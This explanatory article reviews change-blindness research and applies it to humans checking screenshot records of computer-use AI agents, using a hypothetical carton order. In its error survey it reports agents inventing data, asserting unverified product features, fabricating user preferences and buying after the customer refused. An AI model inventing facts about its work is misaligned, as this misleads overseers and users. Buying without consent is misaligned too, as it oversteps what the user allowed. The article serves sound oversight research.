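# Change blindness in reviewing screenshots of AI agent sessions

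## What a reviewer of agent screenshots is asked to see

Change blindness is the failure to notice a visible difference between an earlier and a later view. Psychologists have studied it in the laboratory since the 1970s, using text, photographs and film. It is now also relevant to checking the work that AI agents do on a computer. An agent's session leaves a series of screenshots, which a reviewer pages through to check, for example, whether the agent ordered the right goods or wrote to the right address. The reviewer may miss a number that changes between one screenshot and a later one, even when it is clearly legible in both.

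### The agent and its record

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates a browser or desktop by reading the screen, clicking and typing. The user writes an instruction in ordinary language, and the agent carries it out with the same buttons, menus and form fields a person would use. In *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents*, Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2026) reviewed nine of these systems, including OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use, which variously run on desktops, in browsers and on phones. One of the design questions they drew from the review, which they call retainability, is whether the product keeps a history of the agent's activity so that the user can go back and verify it.

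When a product keeps a session record, the user has the screenshots and action descriptions from one agent task. Each screenshot is called a frame. A reviewer inspects the record to decide whether the agent did the task correctly. Human checking of this general kind is common. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed agent systems, of which 74% rely mainly on human evaluation and 68% run at most ten steps before intervention.

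Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, write the record as an alternating sequence:

s₀, a₁, s₁, a₂, …, a_T, s_T

Here s₀ is the screen before the agent does anything, a₁ is its first action (a click, some typing, a scroll), s₁ is the screen after that action, and so on. A task of T actions therefore gives T + 1 frames. Filling in a form may take a handful of actions, while a workflow with many stages may take hundreds, and a failure may show in only one frame in the middle.

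Magentic-UI, an open-source research prototype from Microsoft, is a good example of what a reviewer sees. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a window with text on the left and the agent's browser on the right. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people check Magentic-UI's work, describes each half in more detail. The left half shows the user's task, then the steps of the agent's plan, with each action described under its step. It also includes summaries of groups of actions and, at the end, a final answer. The right half shows the browser live while the agent works and keeps a series of screenshots for later. Clicking the icon beside an action opens the matching screenshot.

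The layout affects what a reviewer is likely to look at. When the agent finishes a step of the plan, the interface collapses that step's actions to keep the window readable. A reviewer who returns later sees the summaries first and has to open the step and click to see a particular screenshot.

The text is also the agent's own account of its actions, and it can contain small errors. Rosset and colleagues reproduce a record of a shopping task in which the agent wrote "Caron" instead of "Cardon" in its action history. Because of such errors, their automatic checker gives the screenshots precedence over the agent's claims.

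Magentic-UI takes screenshots at regular intervals, so a value can change between two frames without any frame showing the change as it happens. The system also captured some pages before they had loaded, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues retook those screenshots by hand when preparing records for one of their studies.

*Just Do It!?* (2025) describes another review tool, which shows the instruction, the agent's reasoning and actions, and the screenshots in a single view, with controls for stepping forward and back.

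### Change blindness and inattentional blindness

Change blindness is the failure to notice a difference between two views. A traveller reads "platform 3" on a departure board, looks down to put away a ticket, looks up again and walks to platform 3, although the board now reads "platform 8". Both numbers are legible, but to notice the change the traveller has to remember the first and compare it with the second, and nothing prompts that comparison. In experiments, people sometimes search for many seconds before they find a large difference between two alternating pictures, even though they know there is one.

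Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something unexpected in plain view while attending to something else. For example, a driver looking for a house number might not see the cyclist ahead. This can happen within a single view, even if nothing in it changes.

Inattentional blindness and change blindness also differ in how much a warning helps. Telling people beforehand about the unexpected object removes most inattentional blindness, but change blindness persists even in people who are looking for a change, as long as they don't know where it will be. A warning that "something may have changed" therefore still leaves a reviewer with the whole screen to search, unlike an instruction to "check the recipient". It can be hard to tell which failure caused a given miss. For example, a reviewer who follows the agent's typing into an address field and overlooks a wrong number further up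 the page may have seen the number without comparing it, or may never have looked at it.

### What changed, and is it right?

Someone paging through a session record makes two comparisons, usually without separating them.

Reviewers may be asked to compare a screenshot with an earlier one and identify what changed. This takes no knowledge of the agent's task. Most changes are harmless, such as a menu opening, the page scrolling or an advertisement rotating. Change blindness is the failure to notice a change when making this comparison.

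The reviewer also compares a single screenshot with the instruction to judge whether it is right. This requires a clear idea of what the user wanted, but no memory of earlier screenshots. Reviewers can still miss errors for other reasons. They may read an address by its general shape, or check the item that seems difficult and skip the one that seems obvious.

Reviewers also have to use judgement, because an instruction rarely covers everything. Rosset and colleagues had their annotators ask whether a reasonable user would consider the task done, and assumed that such a user would accept a price of $5.95 rounded to $6 but not a warranty that nobody asked for. Reviewers have less room for judgement with quantities, dates and email addresses, since even a small error makes an email address wrong.

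Comparing the last frame with the instruction checks only the things the instruction mentions, so a reviewer also needs to compare frames with each other. Rosset and colleagues found that a list of criteria written from the task cannot anticipate every unrequested side effect, such as an extra item in the basket, and they gave their checker a separate pass through the record to look for them. Asking what changed gives a reviewer a chance of seeing the extra item arrive, which they may miss if they check only the listed fields.

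### An order for 12 cartons

In a hypothetical task, an agent must order 12 cartons for delivery on 14 May and send the confirmation to dana.reeve@example.com. It finishes in nine actions, which gives ten screenshots.

| Frame | What the screen shows | Quantity | Delivery date | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Supplier's home page | – | – | – |
| 2 | Search results for cartons | – | – | – |
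| 3 | Order form, newly opened | empty | 4 May | empty |
| 4 | Order form after the agent enters the quantity | 12 | 4 May | empty |
| 5 | Lower part of the form, with the delivery address | out of view | out of view | out of view |
| 6 | Page reloading, mostly blank | – | – | – |
| 7 | Order form after the reload | 21 | 4 May | empty |
| 8 | Order form after the agent types the recipient | 21 | 4 May | dana.reeves@example.com |
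| 9 | Order summary | 21 | 4 May | dana.reeves@example.com |
| 10 | Confirmation that the order has gone through | 21 | 4 May | dana.reeves@example.com |

The errors are easy to see in this table because it shows only three values from ten crowded screens, lined up for comparison. A reviewer working from the record has to find and compare these values, each of which is a few characters among logos, prices, buttons and addresses.

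Of the three errors, change blindness applies only to the quantity, which was correct at first and then changed. The agent typed 12, as its action description for frame 4 correctly records, but the form showed 21 after the page reloaded. A reviewer who checks frame 4 against the instruction will find that the quantity matches, and may well not check it again. After that, the reviewer can catch the error only by checking the quantity against the instruction a second time or by comparing frame 7 with frame 4, the last frame in which the field was visible. Comparing frame 7 with the frame just before it doesn't help, because that frame shows a blank page.

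The recipient's address is wrong from the moment the agent enters it. An empty field is filled in between frames 7 and 8, which is easy to see, but the reviewer expects that change, and noticing it doesn't help them tell whether the address has an extra letter. No earlier frame shows the correct address, so the reviewer can only check it against the instruction.

The delivery date is wrong because the page defaulted to 4 May and the agent left it there. Even a perfect comparison of all ten frames would show no difference in that field, so a reviewer who looks only for changes will miss the error every time. People have similar trouble with defaults when they do a task themselves. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave people web pages with pre-selected settings that worked against the user, and only a third of those who did the task themselves changed the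 setting. Those pages were designed to mislead, so the same rate can't be assumed for an ordinary delivery date.

The errors also differ in where the fault begins. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) reports a study in which ten graduate students in AI labelled failed agent records, marking both the root-cause step and the first step at which the failure became visible. For the recipient error, both steps are frame 8. The quantity goes wrong during the reload, and the wrong value becomes visible at frame 7. The date 4 May is on screen from frame 3, but it is not yet a mistake because the agent still has time to correct it. It becomes a mistake when the agent moves on to the order summary without touching the field, and nothing on the screen then marks the omission.

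None of the three errors triggers a warning. The supplier's site accepts 21 cartons, a date in May and a well-formed email address, and frame 10 looks the same as it would after a correct order.

### The available evidence

No published experiment appears to have measured change blindness in people reviewing agent screenshots. There are a few small studies of people checking agents' work, and a much larger literature on change blindness in other tasks.

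The closest studies are by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, who ran three studies of 12 people each using Magentic-UI records and found that participants missed small but consequential errors. Most of the tasks were questions to research on the web, so participants judged an answer more often than a form field. Tang and colleagues had 22 people oversee Operator by watching recordings, but video shows motion that a row of still frames does not capture. Cheng and colleagues studied 20 participants, but a researcher played the agent and the questions were about what users want from such a product.

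*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) covers errors closer to the silent kind in the carton order. Its 36 participants worked with a coding agent that sometimes delivered a faulty program that still passed the displayed checks. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects, and most of those who missed one were confident in the result. They could run and test the code, which a reviewer can't do with a finished order.

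Research in which people label agent records provides another kind of evidence. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, two annotators working independently agreed on whether the agent had completed the task in 89% to 99% of records, depending on the agent. This is limited evidence that they were right, because two people who overlook the same digit also agree. Rosset and colleagues had annotators judge 106 records and then showed them an automatic checker's verdict and scores. The annotators reversed 16.6% of their judgements of the outcome, nearly all from success to failure. Some may have deferred to the checker, but Rosset and colleagues think it alerted them to failures they had missed.

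The larger literature covers four related activities. Perception experiments show that change blindness exists and what causes it, mostly using photographs and simple displays, with viewers who lose nothing by missing a change. Ballot studies test whether voters notice that a printout or summary screen lists a candidate they did not choose, which is close to checking frame 9 against the instruction. Data-entry studies examine how people check typed values against a source, as a reviewer would to catch the misspelled address. Studies of monitoring displays, such as those in control rooms, involve people who must notice a changed value on a busy screen while doing something else, which most closely matches the case of the quantity that went from 12 to 21.

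## Why a change between two screenshots goes unseen

If the quantity in the carton order had changed from 12 to 21 while the reviewer was looking at the form, the reviewer would very probably have noticed. When digits change on a screen, the spot flickers briefly. This flicker, called a transient, draws attention, and the eyes usually follow. The reviewer then reads the new number without needing to remember the old one.

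A transient has this effect only if it stands out. If the whole screen goes blank for a moment, every part of it flashes when the picture returns, and the flash at the quantity field is one among hundreds. An eye movement does much the same, because the image smears across the retina while the eyes are moving. So does a cut in a film, or a page on which many things change together. The viewer then has no cue to the location of the change and has to search by picking an item, holding it in memory, finding it in the next view and deciding whether the two match. A crowded screen may require dozens of these comparisons. People miss a change because they give up before reaching the right item, or because they reach it and the comparison fails.

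In *To See or Not to See*, Rensink, O'Regan and Clark (1997) trace this account to two kinds of experiment that had seemed unrelated. In one, people saw an array of letters or simple figures for up to half a second, then a gap, then a second array, and guessed whether anything was different. Once the gap exceeded 60 to 70 milliseconds, they did badly, scoring about as well as if they could keep track of only four or five items. In the other, a computer altered a picture while the viewer's eyes were moving, and viewers did well only when their eyes were moving toward the altered object. Each result could have a narrower explanation, since the arrays may have been on screen too briefly to take in, and vision may work differently during eye movements.

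### The flicker task

Rensink and colleagues devised the flicker task to test whether attention explained both results. Two versions of an image alternate, with a short blank between them, until the viewer finds the difference. The viewer has plenty of time and can look anywhere.

The images were 48 colour photographs of real scenes, and ten people took part in each experiment. In each photograph, one object appeared and disappeared, changed colour, or moved. The sequence ran original, original, altered, altered. Each picture stayed on screen for 240 milliseconds and was followed by a grey blank for 80 milliseconds, so the display switched between the original and altered versions every 640 milliseconds. The sequence repeated until the viewer pressed a key or a minute had passed. Viewers also had to describe the change, so that lucky guesses didn't count.

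Rensink and colleagues sorted the changes by how much the altered object mattered to the scene. Five other people briefly described each photograph. Something that at least three of them mentioned was of central interest, and something that none mentioned was of marginal interest. Viewers took 4.7 seconds on average to find a central change and 10.9 seconds to find a marginal one, although the marginal changes covered more of the picture. In one photograph, a railing behind some people shifted by about three degrees of visual angle, and viewers took 10.4 seconds to find the change. They took 2.6 seconds when a helicopter moved about as far in another photograph. A few changes took more than 50 seconds to find.

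Without the blanks, the average fell to 0.9 seconds, and central and marginal changes no longer differed. So importance matters mainly when no transient leads people straight to the change and they have to search for it.

Two further experiments tested simpler explanations. The first tested whether viewers had too little time to memorize each picture. Rensink and colleagues kept each version on screen for 560 milliseconds without a break, longer than the roughly 400 milliseconds that earlier work had found necessary, and search times hardly changed. The second tested whether the flicker made the pictures hard to see. People found the changing object much faster when a word shown beforehand named it, which they could not have done if the object were hard to make out.

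Words that named the wrong object did not help people notice the change. Rensink and colleagues concluded that having attended to an object earlier does not help someone notice a later change to it. The person has to be attending to the object when it changes, or still be holding it in short-term memory. Reading the quantity carefully in frame 4 therefore does little to help a reviewer notice a later change to it once their attention has moved to the delivery address.

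Even when a clear transient reveals a change, viewers often can't say what was there before. In *Attentive and Pre-Attentive Processes in Change Detection and Identification*, Hughes, Caplovitz and colleagues (2012) showed nine observers, including two of the researchers, a ring of 18 coloured shapes for half a second, then changed one shape with no gap. Observers kept their eyes on the centre of the ring. They noticed 93.1% of the changes and nearly always pointed to the right place. When they noticed a change, they could name the new item 77.9% of the time but the old one only 18.5% of the time, where chance was 6.7%. Someone who sees the quantity field flash may therefore know that the number changed and is now 21, but not that it was 12.

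### Other ways to hide a change

People can miss a change even when the interruption doesn't cover it. In *Change-blindness as a result of 'mudsplashes'*, O'Regan, Rensink and Clark (1999) spattered a few small, high-contrast shapes over a picture at the moment they changed something else in it. The altered area stayed in full view, but people still missed large changes. The splashes produce their own transients, which compete with the one from the change.

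Viewers miss changes across film cuts, even changes to the people they are watching. *Demystifying visual awareness* describes an experiment by Levin and Simons in which two women sit talking at a table. Between shots, one woman's scarf disappears, the other's arms move and the plates change.

*The hazards of perception*, a study of driver education, describes an experiment in which an experimenter talked to pedestrians. During each conversation, workmen carried a door between the two, and a second person behind the door took the experimenter's place. Only half of the pedestrians noticed the change.

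A slow change can go unseen even though nothing interrupts the view. The colour of a wall, for example, may drift so gradually that it never produces a transient strong enough to attract attention. *A Three-Feature Model to Predict Colour Change Blindness* therefore counts gradual disruptions alongside abrupt ones such as flicker, eye movements and mudsplashes. In all these cases, nothing draws the viewer's attention to where the change occurs.

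### Which changes take longest to find

When people have to search for a change, both its importance and its visual strength affect how long they take. Zuiderbaan, van Leeuwen and Dumoulin (2017) separated the two in *Change Blindness Is Influenced by Both Contrast Energy and Subjective Importance*. They measured importance using lines that five people had drawn over each photograph to mark what mattered in it. They measured visual strength using contrast energy, a measure of how much the brightness of pixels in a small patch differs from the patch's average. Sixty people then searched greyscale photographs for changes in a flicker task that alternated 600-millisecond images with 100-millisecond blanks.

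The median search took 7.1 seconds when a change was low in both contrast and importance. High contrast alone reduced it to 5.5 seconds and high importance alone to 5.3, but when a change was high in both, the median was 1.9 seconds. That is faster than two independent chances of noticing would produce. The effect of importance alone is a little less certain, because it narrowly missed statistical significance in a second analysis that ranked the changes instead of splitting them into high and low. A changed digit in a form field matters a great deal to a reviewer who has the instruction in mind, but it alters very little of the page's brightness pattern. If the results for photographs apply to screenshots, the median time to find such a change would be more than five seconds.

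The position of a change also affects how quickly people find it. In *Emotion has no impact on attention in a change detection flicker task* (Bendall and Thompson, 2015), 51 people searched for an object that vanished from either the middle of a photograph or the area around it, with half-second blanks between images. They found the central changes faster. The experiment mainly tested mood, and being in a good or bad mood made no difference.

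Smaller changes also take longer to find. In *Detecting multiple simultaneous and sequential feature changes*, Wright, Pellaers and deKergommeaux (2024) used 16 short lines instead of photographs to control exactly how much one line changed. People found a line that turned by 90 degrees in 2.7 seconds and one that turned by 45 degrees in 2.9. In a more varied display, they took 5.6 seconds to find a line that changed only in colour, size or orientation, 4.2 seconds when two of these features changed together, and 3.6 seconds when all three did.

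All of those changes happened to one line. A screen on which many different things change is probably harder to check rather than easier. Hughes and colleagues list many changes at once among the conditions that overwhelm the detection of transients. If a form reloads with a new banner, a refreshed price and a different quantity, the banner and the price give the reviewer two more places to search.

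People are quicker to notice that something has appeared than that something has gone. In *Behavioural and electrophysiological modulations of onset primacy in visual change detection*, Qiu, Lowe and colleagues (2025) showed participants photographs of small objects on a round table, blanked the screen for 100 milliseconds, then showed the table again with one object more or one fewer. Participants saw each pair once and indicated which side had changed. They took 469 milliseconds for an appearance and 577 for a disappearance. The researchers told a second group to favour disappearances and trained them mostly on those, but this group still took 69 milliseconds longer for a disappearance than for an appearance. Accuracy was about 96% to 97% in every case, so the difference was in speed. The task was easy, with six to nine well-spaced objects.

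Qiu and colleagues cite earlier work by Cole and colleagues in which people located additions more accurately than changes to an existing object's colour or brightness. This suggests that a reviewer will more easily notice an agent filling in an empty field than changing a quantity from 12 to 21.

People also differ in how well they notice changes. *Subdomains of executive function correlate with accuracy on a change detection task* (Norman, Conduit and colleagues, 2026) links performance to the mental abilities people use to direct their own thinking. It remains open whether the same abilities make someone better at reading agent records.

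### What happens to the first view

A viewer looking for a change compares what is on screen with a memory of what was there before, and psychologists disagree about what that memory contains. The viewer may never have stored the first view in enough detail, or the second view may have overwritten it. The viewer may also have both views available but fail to compare them.

According to *Memory representations during slow change blindness*, researchers first took these experiments to show that people keep only a small fraction of a scene. The results from Hughes and colleagues fit that interpretation fairly well. Their observers could seldom name the old item, and in a later experiment they did better when the ring held fewer items, as one would expect if people can store only a few. Yet their 18.5% accuracy was well above chance, and Hughes and colleagues estimate that observers took in about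 two items without directing attention to either.

Rensink and colleagues inferred from the flicker task that new visual input overwrites whatever the viewer is not attending to. People retain a detailed trace of a picture, called iconic memory, for roughly 300 milliseconds after it disappears. The blanks in the task lasted only 80 milliseconds, so the trace of the first picture should have been intact when the second arrived. If the two had coexisted, viewers could have found a moved object by looking for one that seemed doubled, but they couldn't. The follow-up paper, *On the Failure to Detect Changes in Scenes Across Brief Interruptions*, varied the preview and the kind of interruption, and also supported the view that early visual memory is volatile and attention stabilises it.

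Wright and colleagues argue that comparison becomes less efficient the more alike the two versions are. Their finding that people notice larger changes sooner is the main evidence here for failed comparison, but it is weaker than it looks because a blurred memory of the first view would produce the same result. A person who remembers only that a line was roughly upright can tell that it is now horizontal, but may not notice a smaller turn.

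In another experiment by the same group, one line changed its colour, then its size, then its orientation in successive displays. People took 3.6 seconds to find it, compared with 4.5 seconds for a line that kept switching a single feature and 2.5 seconds for one that changed all three at once. Wright and colleagues think that viewers remembered several earlier versions of the line, with the older ones partly faded, and conclude that poor memory and poor comparison both contribute to change blindness.

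*Demystifying visual awareness* puts more emphasis on the viewer's task. In its account of the film with the vanishing scarf, viewers who don't know to look for continuity errors try to follow the scene in general. They may take in a lot of information, but not in a form that tells them whether the scarf has vanished. This account also fits a reviewer who pages through screenshots to get the gist of what the agent did. Such a reviewer is paying attention, but isn't checking whether, for example, the quantity is still 12.

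People also seem to register some changes that they cannot report. *Implicit Detection Observation in Different Features, Exposure Duration, and Delay* lists several signs of this. When people have to guess which of two objects changed, they choose correctly more often than chance. They also respond more slowly on trials with an unseen change than on trials with no change, and they look longer at the place where the change happened.

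Lyyra, Wikgren and Astikainen (2010), in *Event-related potentials reveal rapid registration of features of infrequent changes during change blindness*, looked for signs in the brain's electrical activity that viewers register a change before they report it. Thirteen people searched for a change in a flickering photograph. One presentation in five showed an altered version, which they saw about 14 times on average before reporting the change. During that period, their brain responses to the two versions differed within 60 to 100 milliseconds of the picture's appearance. This counts against the claim that the altered feature leaves no trace. It is weaker evidence that the brain had detected a change, as Lyyra and colleagues acknowledge, because such an early difference may only reflect a fresh response to a feature the viewer had not just seen repeatedly.

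The explanations differ in whether a reviewer might be able to recall the old value. A direct question might help if the value is still in memory, but if the reviewer never stored it or has since lost it, they can find it only in the earlier screenshot. If the reviewer's brain responds to the change but they never report it, that response doesn't prevent them from approving the order.

### Missing what is in plain view

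The wrong quantity stays on screen from frame 7 to frame 10, so a reviewer can also miss it through inattentional blindness. In the best-known demonstration, from 1999, Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris filmed two teams passing basketballs, one in white shirts and one in black. While viewers counted one team's passes, a woman carrying an umbrella or a person in a gorilla suit walked through the players. About half of the viewers didn't notice.

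Viewers who counted passes by the team in black noticed the black gorilla more often than those who counted passes by the team in white. People seem to focus on the features their task requires, which makes them more likely to notice an unexpected thing that shares those features. By the same logic, a reviewer looking for red error messages may be less likely to notice a black number in an ordinary box, though applying the basketball result to forms is a guess.

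Expertise does not reliably prevent oversights. In 2013 Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to look for nodules in CT scans of the lungs. The last case included a picture of a gorilla about 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the 24 did not report it, and eye tracking showed that most of those 20 had looked directly at it.

This study is closer to screenshot review than the basketball film is, because a radiologist scrolls back and forth through a stack of still images at their own pace. But the gorilla was irrelevant to the radiologists' search for nodules, while a reviewer is supposed to check the quantity. The result therefore applies more to an unrequested extra item in the basket than to a wrong value in a field that the instruction names.

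A warning helps much less against change blindness than against inattentional blindness. Rensink and colleagues suggest this is because a little attention spread across the scene appears to be enough to see that an object is there, but not to see that it has changed.

Most studies ask people afterwards whether they noticed anything and take a "no" as proof that they saw nothing. Makaela Nartker and colleagues challenged this assumption in online experiments published in 2025, with more than 25,000 participants in total. Participants did a demanding visual task while something unexpected appeared on the screen. Those who said they had noticed nothing unusual were still asked about it, and as a group they did better than chance on questions such as which side it had been on or what colour it was. The experiments also showed that people lean towards "no" when they are unsure, so some apparent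 blindness is caution about reporting a faint impression.

The challenge affects the theory of inattentional blindness more than the practical risk. A reviewer who faintly senses something odd on the page may well still answer yes when asked only whether the order looks right. The reviewer might report more if asked a pointed question, but better-than-chance accuracy across thousands of people doesn't make one person's answer reliable.

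### From the laboratory to a row of frames

The correspondences below are inferences from how the experiments work and how agents' screenshots look, not findings from session records.

| In the session record | Laboratory condition it resembles | Where the likeness weakens |
|---|---|---|
| A frame that shows a page still loading | The blank in the flicker task | The frame stays up until the reviewer moves on, often far longer than 80 milliseconds |
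| Scrolling between two frames | Many changes at once | The field may leave the screen altogether |
| A move to another page | A film cut | The same value may turn up in a new place and format |
| A pop-up, banner or rotating advertisement | Mudsplashes | A pop-up may cover the field, and may stay for several frames |
| The reviewer's glance at the text and back | A change during an eye movement | The glance may last several seconds |
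| The reviewer following the cursor or the typing | Counting one team's passes | The overlooked value is part of what the reviewer should check |

Syntagm, a design consultancy, remarked that the description of a typical change blindness experiment could also describe someone using a web browser, who looks at a page, clicks a link, and sees a new page after a blank. Syntagm expected little or no change blindness with desktop software, where screens change instantly. A session record loses that advantage because screenshots preserve only the states before and after a change. Even if the form switched from 12 to 21 in an instant while the agent was working, the reviewer can't see the transient.

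Paging from one screenshot to the next can create a motion signal where the two differ, but only if the viewer program replaces the first image directly with the second, the page is at the same scroll position in both, and the reviewer is looking at the image at that moment. Many review tools make this unlikely. In Magentic-UI, the reviewer opens each screenshot from an icon beside the agent's action, and so is looking at the text when the image changes.

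Of the causes of change blindness, gradual change applies least well to screenshots. When an agent takes a screenshot every few seconds, a slow drift on a live page becomes a series of steps, each of which might be large enough to see. The nearest equivalent may be a basket total that rises by a small amount from one screenshot to the next.

Search times from the flicker task don't apply directly to reviewing screenshots. In that task, the change repeats every fraction of a second, the viewer knows that there is one, and the trial usually ends only when the viewer finds it. A reviewer who pages through a record once gets one chance at each change, as in the experiment by Qiu and colleagues, and can't be sure that there is anything to find. These differences should make changes in a record easier to miss. But a reviewer can narrow the search, because most of a form consists of labels that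 never matter and the instruction identifies a few fields in advance. If the reviewer uses this knowledge, it resembles the helpful word cues that Rensink and colleagues gave. A reviewer can also stop and go back, unlike a participant in a one-chance experiment.

### What hides the change from 12 to 21

In frame 4 of the carton order, the reviewer looks at the right field because a number has just appeared where it was empty, and the action description mentions that number. The reviewer reads 12, is satisfied, and now holds the value in short-term memory.

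In frame 5, the agent has scrolled down to the lower part of the form, so everything on the screen is different and the quantity is out of view. The reviewer now has the delivery address to check, and reading it takes the same limited memory that held the 12. If Rensink and colleagues are right about what happens when attention moves on, the reviewer loses any advantage in noticing a later change to the quantity at this frame, before the number has visibly changed.

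Frame 6 is mostly blank because the page is reloading. It acts like the grey field in the flicker task, except that it comes after the scroll has moved the quantity out of view. A reviewer has little reason to stay on this frame and will probably move on at once.

In frame 7 the form reappears with 21 in the quantity field. Every label, box and button appears at the same moment, so the transient at the quantity field doesn't stand out. To catch the error by noticing the change, the reviewer would have to think of the quantity unprompted, recall the 12 from three frames earlier, and compare the two numbers. Both numbers use the same two digits, which probably makes the difference harder to spot.

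Between frames 7 and 8 the agent types the recipient's address, which draws attention away from the earlier change. A reviewer who follows the typing is like the viewers who counted passes. Having first missed the change through change blindness, the reviewer can keep missing it through inattentional blindness for the rest of the record.

If frames 4 and 7 appeared one after the other with no gap, at the same scroll position, the digits would flicker and would probably draw the reviewer's eye. But the scroll and the reload come between them, so a reviewer who goes through the record in order never sees one right after the other.

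## Which wrong values, recipients and quantities people miss

The three errors in the carton order are invented, but agents make similar ones. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Recovery*, traced 619 failed runs by six agents back to the step that caused each failure. The tasks were long and often required several applications, for example to find a figure in a document and then use it in an order. Some of the failures would be fairly obvious to a reviewer, such as the 12.7% in which the agent ran out of steps and the 12.6% in which it took an action that changed nothing. Other failures end in a result that looks finished but contains an error.

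### Errors that agents leave on the screen

These are the errors in *CUA-Recovery* most likely to put a wrong value, recipient or item in front of a reviewer.

| Error | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invented data | 9.1% | An email gives a 26 June deadline for a project whose description the agent never opened |
| Wrong scope | 8.1% | The agent opens the 2023 tax return when the task needs the 2024 one |
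| Wrong control | 7.3% | Five events go into a local calendar instead of the shared one, so nobody receives an invitation |
| Click or typing in the wrong place | 6.0% | The text of a post goes into the browser's search bar |
| Misread detail | 5.8% | The agent counts ten award categories as nine and orders nine trophies |

In a further 5.8% of failures, the agent entered the wrong text, value or file path. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) gives the example of an agent that saved a file in the user's home folder, which was the wrong location for the task. Together these six types make up about 42% of the failures.

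In every example, the error is readable in at least one screenshot. The email shows the 26 June deadline and the order form shows nine trophies, but nothing else on those screens contradicts them. To catch the trophy error, a reviewer has to go back to the document that lists the categories and recount them.

That document may be a long way back in the record. Hu and colleagues also marked the first step at which each error became explicit, and the median delay was 17 steps. In 60% of the failures where the error became explicit, it did so only at the final step. When the agents resumed their own failed runs without a warning, they recognised that something had gone wrong in at most 44% of cases.

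People make a different mix of mistakes at a computer than agents do. Hu and colleagues sampled a collection of human demonstrations and estimated that misclicks, typing errors and similar errors caused 84.3% of its failures. Such errors caused 19.1% of the agents' failures. A reviewer who expects an agent to make the same mistakes as a colleague may look for typing errors and miss a correctly typed number that came from the wrong document.

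Agents still misclick, often hitting something next to the intended target. *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 300 tasks across phones, desktops and the web. It describes agents that click an adjacent button, type into the wrong field, or pick the wrong cell, especially in dense office files. It also describes agents that forget a value they copied from another application, especially in tasks that use several applications, and agents that make the right edit on screen but never save it, so the screenshot looks correct.

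*MatToolBench* (2026), a test of agents in materials science software, reports that an agent using one model misplaced at least one click in about 30% of the runs inspected. The agent recovered in half of those runs. In one of the others, it kept clicking the wrong toolbar icons and opened 19 data tables while trying to compare two spectra.

When an agent chooses the wrong item from a list of similar ones, the error is harder to spot than an obvious mess. *Can Agents Work for Everyone?* (2026) describes a phone agent that opened the wrong video from the right list, although the instruction named the correct one and it was already on the screen. In *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote textbook formulas for quantities such as book value per share, but the formulas pointed to cells that didn't match the layout of the workbook. A reviewer can miss this kind of error because the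 formula looks sensible and the cell shows a number.

How often an agent hits the wrong control depends partly on the interface. In *Augmenting Interface Usability Heuristics for Reliable Computer-Use Agents*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built pairs of word processors with the same functions but different designs. Larger buttons and visible labels cut the share of runs that one agent system failed through misplaced actions from 42% to 12% according to an automatic rater, and from 33% to 11% according to human raters. Because the ratings differ, error shares from automatic raters, including several in this section, are approximate.

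Shopping errors are the most similar to the carton order. *Shopping Companion* (2026) sorts 69 failed GPT-5 runs by type of error. In 27 of them, the agent claimed that a product had some feature, such as being safe for pets, without confirming it on the product page. It had usually guessed from the product's title. In nine runs it picked several products when the task asked for only one, and in seven it made up a user preference.

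In *ShopSimulator* (2026), Claude-4-Sonnet shopped for a customer played by a language model. In nearly 80% of the errors at the buying step, the agent bought something without confirming the details or after the customer had explicitly said no. The shop's confirmation page would look the same if the customer had approved the purchase.

These counts cover which errors occur, but not how often a person would notice them. The best evidence on that comes from people reading texts, confirming payments and comparing strings of characters.

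### Words that are close in meaning

Psychologists who study reading also test change blindness with text. People read a short passage twice and say whether any word is different the second time. *Linguistic focus and good-enough representations* (Sturt, Sanford and colleagues, 2004) reports two such experiments, which varied how close the new word was in meaning to the old one and whether the sentence put that word in focus.

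A word is in focus when the sentence marks it as the important part. In a made-up example, "It was the invoice that Tom lost" puts the focus on the invoice, and "It was Tom who lost the invoice" puts it on Tom. Changing "invoice" to "receipt" shifts the meaning a little, while changing it to "umbrella" shifts it a lot.

People were more likely to miss a change between words of similar meaning, especially when the word was out of focus. Sturt and colleagues concluded that readers don't always store a word's full meaning. They keep as much detail as they need at the time, and they keep more when the word is in focus. Someone who remembers only that Tom lost some paperwork won't notice the change to "receipt".

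Sanford, Sturt and colleagues called this effect "text change-blindness" in their talk *Depth of processing, underspecification, and text change-blindness*. They connected it with the way people overlook errors that are present from the start. The standard example is the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take onto the ark?" Many people answer "two", though they know that the ark was Noah's. In 1988 Serge Brédart and Karin Modolo found that people notice the error much more often when the sentence begins "It was Moses who". Readers see only one version of the text, so this is closer to judging one frame against the instruction than to comparing two frames.

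Readers sometimes catch a change even when the new word is close in meaning to the old one. In *Change detection* (2010), people read pairs of sentences in which a noun such as "flower" could become "plant", "rose" or "prince". Those who read both sentences in English caught nearly all the changes, whatever the new word was and whether or not it was in focus. Bilinguals who read the first sentence in English and the second in French caught fewer, and how well they did depended on both focus and the difference in meaning.

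One likely reason is that the bilinguals couldn't match the words by sight and had to compare meanings from memory. If so, a reviewer is better off when a value keeps the same form throughout the record. If a date appears as "14 May" on the order form and "05/14" in the summary, the reviewer has to translate one before comparing the two, and can't compare any detail they lost in the first reading.

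It is uncertain how far these results apply to forms, because the experiments used ordinary prose and participants knew they were looking for a changed word. The results carry over most naturally to labels and units. "US$" and "A$" both mean dollars, and "case" and "carton" both mean a box of goods, so a reviewer who remembers only the rough meaning could accept either. The numbers 12 and 21 aren't close in meaning in the same way, but both are believable order quantities, so a reviewer who remembers only a rough amount could accept either.

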